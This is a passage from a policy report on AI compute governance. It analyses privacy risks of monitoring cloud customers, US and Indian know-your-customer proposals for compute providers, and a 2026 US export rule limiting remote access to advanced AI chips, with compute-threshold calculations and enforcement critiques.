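Customers might reasonably fear that a system built to find dangerous training runs would be used for general surveillance. Governments already make large demands on cloud companies. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts.

The usual reply to privacy objections is that oversight can be limited to the few companies that rent very large amounts of compute, and that privacy laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. Giving a government an existing billing record is still a new use of that record, though the report need not include any of the customer's files. Heim and Egan are therefore too optimistic when they say that controls based on billing records need not involve any privacy trade-off because providers already collect them.

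Detailed physical measurements call for more caution because they can leak secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as "content-agnostic", since the software never opens the model or its data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical measurements to recover the design and parameters of neural networks, and one in which researchers reconstructed users' text from how a model divided its work internally. Someone could therefore use a power probe installed for monitoring to steal the model.

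An auditor could reduce this risk by recording far less detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements. The equipment could also analyse the signal on site, delete the recording, and tell the regulator only whether the signal came from training a model, running a finished one, or neither.

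## What would know-your-customer rules for cloud compute require?

A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours without knowing the customer's real identity. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require it to find out. Banks make similar checks to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed adapting them for companies that rent out AI chips. US officials and legislators have drafted several versions of such a rule, but none appears to have become law.

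### Egan and Heim's scheme

The scheme would cover US companies that provide compute, chiefly the large cloud companies. Egan and Heim leave open whether to include technology companies that train models on their own chips.

The detailed checks would apply only to customers whose compute use exceeds a threshold, initially set at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer at that level could easily afford the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly and could lower it if developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute.

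Egan and Heim expected the scheme to affect only a handful of models at first. A rough calculation shows how far that number could grow. A customer needs about 70 million H100-hours to perform 10^26 operations. The world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 16 million H100s, provide 1.4 × 10^11 chip-hours a year. If customers rented every one of them, at most

(1.4 × 10^11) ÷ (7 × 10^7) = 2,000 customers

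could each reach 10^26 operations in a year. The real number would be far smaller, because a few companies control many of the chips. At a threshold of 10^25 the limit would be 20,000.

A provider would add up all the compute a customer used, since it can't easily tell which chip-hours went into which model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so a threshold of 10^26 for the total could cover a developer whose final run used only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. The scheme would therefore be somewhat stricter than laws that count the compute behind each model, and it would also cover companies that only run finished models. The rule would need a time limit as well. Without one, even a customer with only 1,000 H100s would cross the threshold in about eight years, since those chips perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations a year at 40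 percent of their top speed.

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would then finish its checks before the customer crossed the threshold, or cut off access. Few customers should surprise the provider, because anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with its sales staff.

The provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, its registered address, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key staff and beneficial owners. Egan and Heim follow US financial rules in defining a beneficial owner as a person who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers. It would also ask in general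 terms what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it.

The provider would keep a record of every customer to which it supplied or refused compute above the threshold, but would report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Such a customer might be on the Entity List, have strong ties to a country of concern, be unable to explain where its money came from, or request far more compute than the leading models need. The Commerce Department could order the provider to pause or stop the service, and could fine providers that broke the rules. Egan and Heim would also consider paying whistleblowers for reports of violations.

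### From two executive orders to a proposed rule

The US government first planned to check cloud customers' identities because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. On 19 January 2021, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services. It also called for reports when foreign customers train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

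The Commerce Department combined these instructions in one proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Each provider would have to run a "customer identification programme". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and payment details, and the names of any beneficial owners. It would verify these details through documents or another method, and log the network addresses from which the customer used the account. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

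These checks had no compute threshold, so they would apply to a free trial of one small server as well as to a cluster of 10,000 chips. But they were less demanding than Egan and Heim's. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided against requiring national identity numbers, and let each provider design a programme for its own risks. Providers would send the department an annual certificate with figures such as the number of foreign accounts they had not verified, but would keep the customers' files.

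A foreign reseller would need a similar programme. If the American provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. If the Commerce Department found a pattern of use for cyberattacks, it could also order providers to restrict or ban accounts for one foreign customer or for all customers in a country.

The reports on AI training would go straight to the department. A provider would have 15 days to file one after a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model, or after learning of such a deal. The provider would name the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of operations, and give the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its models from theft, and any thefts in the previous four years. Since a large training run can take months, officials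 could often read the report before the model was finished.

The rule left the definition of a large model to later notices, which the department could update. Executive Order 14110 had set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a large model.

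The duty to report depended on the provider's "knowledge", which included awareness that something was highly probable. Officials could infer that awareness from "willful avoidance of facts", so a provider could not escape the duty by refusing to look. Providers would also have to describe the tools they used to detect large training runs. Even so, an honest provider might not know whether a customer was training a model or running one. Egan and Heim's threshold would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could calculate from the bills which customers had crossed it. Violating the proposed rule could bring civil penalties or, mainly for intentional offences, criminal ones.

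The Commerce Department appears to have neither finalised nor withdrawn the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, though the entry relies on a copy of the rule from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed the department to require the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. His 2021 order still supports the identity checks, so the department could probably finish that part of the rule, but it would need new authority for the rest.

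### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a different version, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill mainly set safety duties for developers, but it also covered operators of large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have to log access to the machines, keep records for seven years, show them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

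A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, with a lower limit for adapting an existing model. To be covered, a cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at 10^15 operations per second each. An operator with 60,000 H100s therefore fell outside the bill, although a customer could perform 10^26 operations on them in about seven weeks.

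The fines for operators were up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones, and $10 million in total for related violations. Renting the compute for a 10^26-operation training run costs about $140 million, so a first fine would hardly have mattered to the operator.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public false confidence even though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This objection applies to the compute threshold, which the cluster rules also used, but not to checking who rents a cluster.

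### The Cloud Security Act and its compulsory predecessor

Congress has considered both compulsory and voluntary reporting by cloud providers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a January draft bill by Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, would have made providers verify all foreign customers. They would also have had to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency about any customer associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term from US tax law.

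The bill that Gottheimer introduced in June with John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, is much weaker. US law generally forbids cloud companies to disclose customers' content or records to the government on their own initiative. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), the bill would let them voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

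Some accounts misleadingly describe the bill as compulsory. Moolenaar says in the same press release that it will "require" cloud companies to verify their users' identity, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes compulsory KYC rules like those in the January draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) supports reading the bill as voluntary, since its full title concerns "exceptions for notifications" to the government. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

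The Act would help a provider that already suspects a customer but fears that reporting the customer would break the law. It adds no penalty for ignorance, so it would do little about a provider that prefers not to look. It also raises a privacy question, since the record cites the legal exceptions for both customers' content and their account records. A version limited to identity, chip-hours and payment would give officials most of what they need to start an investigation.

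Another bill could indirectly make customer checks compulsory. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau of Industry and Security license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says many people see a gap in the bureau's powers over cloud computing, which the bureau's recent controls on advanced chips brought to attention. A provider could hardly apply for the right licence without knowing who its customer was, even though the bill itself does not set out identity checks.

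### India's rule

India has required checks on cloud customers since 2022. Its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) providers to keep customers' verified names and addresses, their reasons for hiring the service, and their ownership details. Companies must keep these records for at least five years after a customer leaves. The order is meant to help investigators of cyberattacks, so it covers small customers as well as large ones and doesn't require companies to file a special report on AI training.

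The table compares the Indian order with the American versions.

| Version | Customers covered | Trigger | Facts collected | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 (proposal) | All large customers | Compute near that of GPT-4 | Owners, directors, purpose, usage | Provider; Commerce for high-risk cases | Fines, orders to stop service |
| Commerce identity checks, 2024 (apparently pending) | Foreign | Any account | Identity, owners, payment, network addresses | Provider; annual certificate to Commerce | Civil or criminal |
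| Commerce training reports, 2024 (apparently pending) | Foreign | Knowledge of a large training run | Identity, operations, dates, chips, security | Commerce | Civil or criminal |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | All large customers | Enough compute for a covered model | Identity, payment, purpose, access logs | Provider; attorney general on request | Up to $10 million in total |
| Gottheimer draft, January 2026 | Foreign | Any account | Identity, links to specified foreign entities | Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies | None in the draft |
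| Cloud Security Act, June 2026 (bill) | Linked to US adversaries | Provider's suspicion | What the provider already has | Commerce | None, as reports are voluntary |
| CERT-In order, 2022 (in force) | All | Any account | Identity, purpose, ownership | Provider; CERT-In on request | Fine or up to a year in prison |

### What would the checks cost?

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its rule would cost American companies between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because officials did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country.

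The estimate allows 20 minutes of a manager's time for each new account, at a cost of $39. It assumes each company opens only 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need the check. That seems far too low for the largest cloud companies, which have customers worldwide. A company that opened a million such accounts would pay $39 million at the same rate, although software could do much of the work for less.

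Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to checking every foreign account, but a weak one to checking the largest customers. Even a $100,000 investigation would add less than 0.1 percent to the bill for a $140 million training run. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and thorough ones for those above the threshold.

### Would foreign customers leave?

Companies that commented on an early outline of the rule in 2021 warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the 2024 version's identity checks as an important step, but wanted the government to hold off on requiring the training reports until allies had adopted matching rules.

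There is a good case for that order, because a developer about to spend $100 million on training has the money and the motive to compare providers in several countries, and might well prefer one that will not report its plans to the US government. If it goes abroad, American officials lose the report and the power to cut off service. Egan and Heim accept that this is a risk in the long run and call for an international body to align the rules. In the short run they rely on the strong position of American cloud companies and the possibility of withholding chips from countries that refuse to cooperate.

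The proposed rule also did not cover foreign subsidiaries, so an American company could easily keep such a customer's revenue without having to report the customer. The customer could move from the parent company to its subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also would not have covered foreign-owned cloud companies that buy their own chips, as Megaspeed did.

In 2022, VPN companies including ExpressVPN and NordVPN removed their servers from India rather than comply with CERT-In's order, which shows that some suppliers will leave a country to avoid customer checks. But those companies sell privacy and could still serve Indian users from servers abroad. A cloud company would find it much harder to give up the American market.

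### Whose privacy would the rules affect?

The i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule. It expected the rule to harm a wide range of companies, internet users who value the security of their information, and US national security. A rule covering every account would create many identity files, which attract thieves.

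The rule would affect American customers too, because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Each provider would have to collect basic details from every customer, verify the identities of the foreign ones, and make reasonable efforts to check anyone who claimed to be American.

Supporters can reply that most of this information would stay with the provider, and that the rule required encryption or similar protection. Neither the identity checks nor Egan and Heim's scheme involves reading customers' code or data. This reply is fairly good for a company renting thousands of chips, but less convincing for a foreign journalist renting a small server, because the provider would have to log the journalist's network addresses and access times. A compute threshold would exempt the journalist, but it would also exempt the hackers Trump's order was written to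 target.

### How easily could a customer evade the checks?

Some companies that commented in 2021 thought skilled hackers would get around identity checks. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology think tank in Washington, supported the government's aim but predicted that the proposed measures would be ineffective. These critics are probably right about small accounts, since a hacker can use a stolen identity and needs the server for only a few days.

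A large developer would find this harder but could exploit the definitions. The proposed rule counted anyone physically in the United States as a "US person" and exempted an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. Five foreign investors with 20 percent each would all fall below the 25 percent threshold for counting as beneficial owners by ownership. The provider would then have to notice that one of them had "substantial control", a phrase the department was still asking for advice on. The two Californian Nvidia customers with Chinese parent companies show that foreign ownership of US customers is a practical problem.

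Egan and Heim would let cloud providers share information to catch customers that split their work among several providers, and they want the government to explain how providers can do this without breaking competition law. They also suggest that the government itself investigate some large customers. It could use intelligence that no cloud company has, and there should be few enough customers above the threshold to make this feasible.

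Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are harder to evade as the order grows. To hide its identity, a developer that needs thousands of chips for months has to invent a company with a believable history, explain where its money came from and convince sales staff that it will pay. KYC rules are therefore likely to work much better against hidden training runs than against ordinary hackers, though a government could afford to build a convincing front company.

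### Foreign customers or every developer?

Under the Commerce rule and SB 1047, cloud companies would collect many of the same facts for different purposes. The Commerce rule was meant to keep foreign attackers and their AI models off American machines, and SB 1047 to hold developers responsible for the safety of their models, wherever they came from.

The difference is clearest for an American start-up that rents 120,000 H100s for seven weeks and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the Commerce rule, the provider would only have to establish that the start-up and its owners were American. If the start-up were French, the provider would have to report the training run within 15 days, however careful the start-up was about safety.

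SB 1047 would have treated the American and French start-ups alike. The provider would have recorded their identity and purpose, and been ready to shut down their work. The developers would also have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and hire an outside auditor. The attorney general could have used the provider's records to find a developer that ignored these duties. Egan and Heim's scheme would also check both start-ups, but most of its "high-risk" signs concern foreign ties, so providers would be less likely to report the American one to officials.

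Executive Order 14110 tried to cover domestic developers separately by directing the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models and from owners of very large computing clusters, regardless of nationality. Trump's revocation ended that instruction too. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, kept safety duties for developers but dropped the duties for cluster operators. State officials can read what developers disclose, but the law doesn't give them cloud companies' customer records, which they could use to look for developers that disclose nothing.

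Egan and Heim suggest that a KYC scheme could eventually connect the two aims by requiring cloud companies to confirm that a large customer followed mandatory safety rules before giving it access. A provider could easily check that a safety plan existed, but a regulator would still have to judge whether the plan was any good, because the provider would be poorly placed to do so, especially if it competed with the customer.

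## What must chip sellers and data centres find out under US export rules?

No US law yet requires cloud companies to check all their large customers, but since 19 November 2026 export rules have required checks on who uses American AI chips abroad. Before selling these chips to a foreign data centre, a company must find out whether the data centre will give Chinese companies large amounts of compute. If so, the company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

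These duties come from BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual consultation. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the rule afterwards.

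### From shipping chips to renting them

A company used to need an export licence to ship an advanced chip to China, but not to let a Chinese customer use the same chip over the internet. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

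The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Small orders were exempt, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The American chipmakers' association, SIA (2025), complained that officials had written the rule without formally consulting the industry and that it could undermine US leadership. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it.

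BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for these sales, but since January 2026 it has considered each application on its merits. The policy requires the Chinese recipient to run know-your-customer checks, so that it doesn't give access to anyone the licence excludes. BIS will struggle to verify those checks, because it can't inspect sites in China without the Chinese government's cooperation.

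On 31 May 2026, BIS then confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips even if it is outside China, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). For the 18 months before that, Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips abroad without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap in the rules. The guidance concerned sales, so Chinese companies could still rent the chips.

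The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power to license remote use. The Senate does not appear to have passed it by early December, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. BIS issued the November rule under its existing powers.

### When a data centre's customers make a licence necessary

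A company needs a licence to export AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they are for a data centre that will give "significant" compute to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company receiving the compute has an ultimate parent based there. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including Iran and North Korea, but China is by far the most important for AI.

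Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 2,000 of them to the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese developer. The seller would need a licence because the customer's parent is Chinese, even though the chips are going to a US ally and both the buyer and its customer are registered there.

If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips are delivered, its owner or operator must get a licence before supplying compute above the threshold. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but the new rule does not, so a company can't avoid it by buying foreign-made servers with Nvidia chips inside.

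Operators also have to add up the compute across "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator that rents 500 H100s to Chinese customers at each of two linked sites is above the threshold, although neither site is above it alone. A Chinese developer could avoid the threshold by renting 500 from each of two unconnected companies, since neither would have to count the other's chips.

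It is less clear whether operators must add together the compute they provide to different customers. BIS refers to compute for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Until BIS clarifies this, a data centre with 100 Chinese customers renting eight chips each would be wise to count all 800. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping compute for customers from China and the other listed countries separate from the rest. It also identifies the method of adding up compute as a key issue for the industry's comments.

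### How much compute is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS sets the threshold for "significant" compute at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The chip's higher speed with 8-bit numbers doesn't change its TPP, because each number has half as many bits. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

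12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. A newer Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of those would be enough. At $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $1.1 million a month to rent, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Megaspeed reportedly bought about 180 times as many.

If a customer ran 760 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed, using 16-bit numbers, the total would be

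760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 operations.

The next table compares this capacity with the thresholds in AI safety laws.

| Threshold in AI law | Operations | Time that 760 H100s would need | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | about 4 days | about 32 |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | about a year | about 3,200 |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10^26 | about 10 years | about 32,000 |

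The export rule therefore applies to much smaller customers than the laws on frontier models do. A Chinese company that stayed just below the limit at one data centre would need about a year to train a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, and could not realistically train one above the Californian threshold. This gap is useful because developers are learning to train good models with less compute.

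TPP measures speed, not total work, so on a literal reading a customer that rents 800 H100s for a week is above the threshold. A customer that rents 700 for five years never is, although it gets more than 200 times as many chip-hours. Customers below the threshold could also seriously misuse finished models. At 40 percent of their top speed, 700 H100s could generate up to about 1.4 million tokens a second with a model of 100 billion parameters, enough to run many AI agents searching for security flaws.

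### What counts as "knowledge"?

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, define knowledge broadly, much as the 2024 proposal on cloud customers did. A company counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer this awareness from the company's "conscious disregard" of facts it had or its wilful avoidance of facts it could have learnt.

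If a salesperson reads in a buyer's business plan that its main customer will be an AI developer in Beijing, and ships 2,000 chips without asking about it, that would be conscious disregard. If the sales manager had told staff never to ask buyers about their customers, that would be wilful avoidance. But a seller that asks sensible questions, receives convincing lies and sees no warning signs probably doesn't have knowledge, and so hasn't broken the rule.

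The test applies at the time of the transaction. But export law also forbids companies to service goods they know were exported illegally, so a chipmaker that later discovers a customer's lie has to consider repairs and technical support as well as future sales.

A broad definition of knowledge makes ignorance a weaker defence, but it doesn't ensure that checking is worthwhile for the seller. In the earlier example of a chip seller that earns $10 million on a sale, the fine had to exceed $150 million before checking became worthwhile. Civil fines under the Export Control Reform Act can reach twice the value of the transaction, so if the sale was worth $15 million, the maximum would be $30 million. The seller would have enough reason to check only if it also feared prosecution or losing the right to export. For a company like Nvidia, losing that right would cost far more than any fine.

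### Who owns the customer, and what is it doing?

BIS expects chip sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the embargoed countries or Macau. This check is broader than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A 30 percent stake held by a Chinese investor doesn't seem to trigger the requirement, but it does give the seller a reason to ask who really runs the company.

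A check of company registers may reveal nothing wrong with a Singapore firm owned personally by a Chinese citizen, because the firm has no Chinese parent company. The rule also covers indirect access, so it still applies if the firm passes its compute on to a developer in Shanghai. The data centre would have to find out who the firm's customers are, as it would with any reseller.

The exception for "commercial recommender systems" makes the customer's purpose relevant too. These systems choose which products or videos to show each user, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But a company such as ByteDance, which recommends videos on TikTok and also develops language models, could use the same chips for both. An operator can put the permitted use in the contract, but it can't tell from its billing records whether the customer complies.

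Monitoring the hardware may not answer the question either. Even with a classifier that can tell training from other work, the operator would need to identify the type of model, because companies also train recommender systems. Asking the customer to let an auditor inspect the work might be simpler.

### The February deadline and five more countries

Data centres that were already giving Chinese customers significant compute when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if the decision is slow. The applications should give BIS a list of foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The list will probably be incomplete, because some operators may close the accounts or say nothing.

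The second main part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS describes these as countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the commerce secretary can add others. The licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer before it receives the chips, when they have the most influence over it.

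Buyers that are based in the United States, or have an American parent company, don't need this licence. If Microsoft orders chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, its supplier has to report to BIS instead. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly. The exemption covers only the country licence, so the supplier would still need a licence if it knew the data centre would give a Chinese company compute above the threshold.

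BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets a related duty for chip factories and packaging companies, which must presume that certain advanced chips are export-controlled AI chips unless the evidence shows otherwise. This makes it harder for a designer to have an AI chip made by describing it as something less powerful. The November rule removes some ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is based, so a factory has to check who owns its customer as well as the chip's design.

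### Who receives the information?

| Company | What it has to find out | Who receives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seller of chips or servers | Whether a data centre will give Chinese or other listed companies compute above the threshold | BIS, if the seller applies for a licence |
| Data centre operator | Customers' headquarters, ultimate parents and compute, plus their purpose if it relies on the exception | The operator's suppliers, and BIS if the operator applies for a licence |
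| Supplier of a US-owned buyer in the five countries | Whether the buyer or its parent is American | BIS, in monthly reports |
| Chip factory or packaging company | Who designed the chip, and where the designer and its parent are based | BIS, if the company applies for a licence |

Most of the information will stay with the companies. If an operator concludes that it has no Chinese customers above the threshold, it can keep the evidence in its own files. Export rules generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years and show them to BIS on request, so investigators can check that conclusion later. But they have to suspect the operator first, because an operator that missed a customer's hidden Chinese parent will have nothing to report.

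Chip sellers will need answers from data centres, which may not want to give their customer lists to Nvidia, an investor in some of their competitors. An operator could instead sign a statement, without naming its customers, that no Chinese company will get compute above the threshold. The seller could rely on the statement unless it had reason to doubt it. If the seller wanted more certainty, an independent auditor could check the customer list.

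The public will learn very little, because US law generally keeps licence applications confidential. The rule doesn't provide for sharing the information with the host country, or with the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general, who enforce laws on AI developers. Malaysia, for example, has to rely on its own inquiries or on whatever US officials choose to share, even though countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter controls on chips under the rule.

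### Could the rule serve AI safety?

BIS's aims overlap with those of AI safety laws. It issued the rule partly out of concern that AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and legislators worry about both when they regulate frontier models. Officials also decide licence applications case by case, so they could make a licence conditional on regular reports about what the customer is training.

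The rule sorts customers by nationality, but a developer of any nationality could train a dangerous model. A French or American developer could rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia for a reckless training run, and the remote-access provision would not require the data centre to report it. If the data centre was not US-owned, the supplier would have needed a country licence for the chips, but BIS would have been checking mainly for diversion. Neither part of the rule requires information about the finished model, its test results or the developer's safety plan.

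The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because the chips inside them aren't exported. A Chinese developer could apparently rent American chips there without this licence. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have covered that case. In January 2025, BIS added a warning sign for a similar situation, which Faegre Drinker describes as a foreign company's US subsidiary paying an American cloud company to train an advanced model and then receiving the model's parameters. The November rule removes the AI Diffusion Rule's export classification for such parameters, so the warning has presumably lost much of its legal force.

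A safety regulator could still build on these checks. To comply, an operator needs to know who owns each large customer and how much compute it uses, two of the main facts in Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme. Extending the duty to large customers of every nationality would mean collecting the same facts about more companies. The regulator could set a higher threshold, perhaps 3,200 H100s, which could reach the EU's systemic-risk level in 90 days. It would also need the power to receive the records, which export law doesn't give it.

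### Can BIS enforce it?

The news site Bureaucracy Times, in *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), objects that BIS has not published country-by-country evidence for choosing these five countries, or shown that new licences would work better than enforcing the existing controls. The second objection is more serious, because BIS blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it, and each new licence application takes time that staff could spend on investigations.

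BIS also has to enforce a rule it did not write, which is unusual. BIS (2026) states in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen this happen before. The officials who decide on licences may therefore have had little chance to say whether they could handle the work.

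Supporters can reply that sellers and data centres will do most of the checking, and that data centres have a strong reason to cooperate because they want to buy newer chips. BIS can cut off a large operator's future supplies without inspecting every building. This threat should work well against a company that plans to stay in business, but poorly against a front company that plans to buy chips once and disappear. The country licences are better suited to dealing with front companies, since officials can ask questions before the chips leave.

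Host governments may also help. Malaysia has advised its data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the United States has blacklisted, including Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). An operator can easily check customers against seven published names, but the advice doesn't help it find unlisted companies with hidden Chinese parents, which takes much more work.

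### Who would lose business?

Some data centre operators in Southeast Asia may refuse anyone with a Chinese connection, even where BIS would have granted a licence, because checking ownership costs money and a licence takes time. The five-country licence favours American cloud companies, since Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia while a local competitor waits for permission.

BIS can answer that it has limited the damage. The exception for recommender systems protects a large commercial use of AI, the threshold spares small customers, and officials can approve harmless projects. The new country licences cover five countries, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have covered the world. This narrower scope meets part of SIA's complaint about the Diffusion Rule, but SIA's objection to the lack of consultation applies again, because BIS invited comments only after the new rule was ready to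 take effect.

Some customers may switch to Chinese chips. American companies would lose those sales, and US officials would no longer learn about the customers' work, because the rule doesn't cover chips made without American technology. How often this happens will depend on how many chips China's manufacturers can spare for export. If they can spare few, many Chinese developers will have to apply for licences, stay below the threshold or hide who they are.

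### Does export law reach remote access?

The strongest legal objection comes from BIS's own earlier opinions. If selling computing capacity is not an export, a foreign data centre could argue that BIS has no authority over its customers. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act might support this argument, since Congress would have little need to give BIS a power it already had.

BIS answers that it is licensing the chips, not the cloud service. Export law has long allowed the government to restrict a product because of its intended use, as with a machine tool that a buyer wants for making missiles. It also treats a change in how somebody abroad uses a controlled product as a "transfer", even if the product never moves. On this view, a data centre that rents its chips to a Chinese developer has changed their use. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier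 position without completely overturning it.

This reasoning is fairly convincing for chips sold after the rule took effect, because the buyer knew the conditions. It is weaker for data centres that bought their chips earlier, when BIS's published opinions said cloud access was outside the rules. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable". A court may never settle the matter, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from much of the usual judicial review and an operator that sued could lose access to new chips while waiting for a ruling.

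## What do data vendors know about training data, and what must be disclosed?

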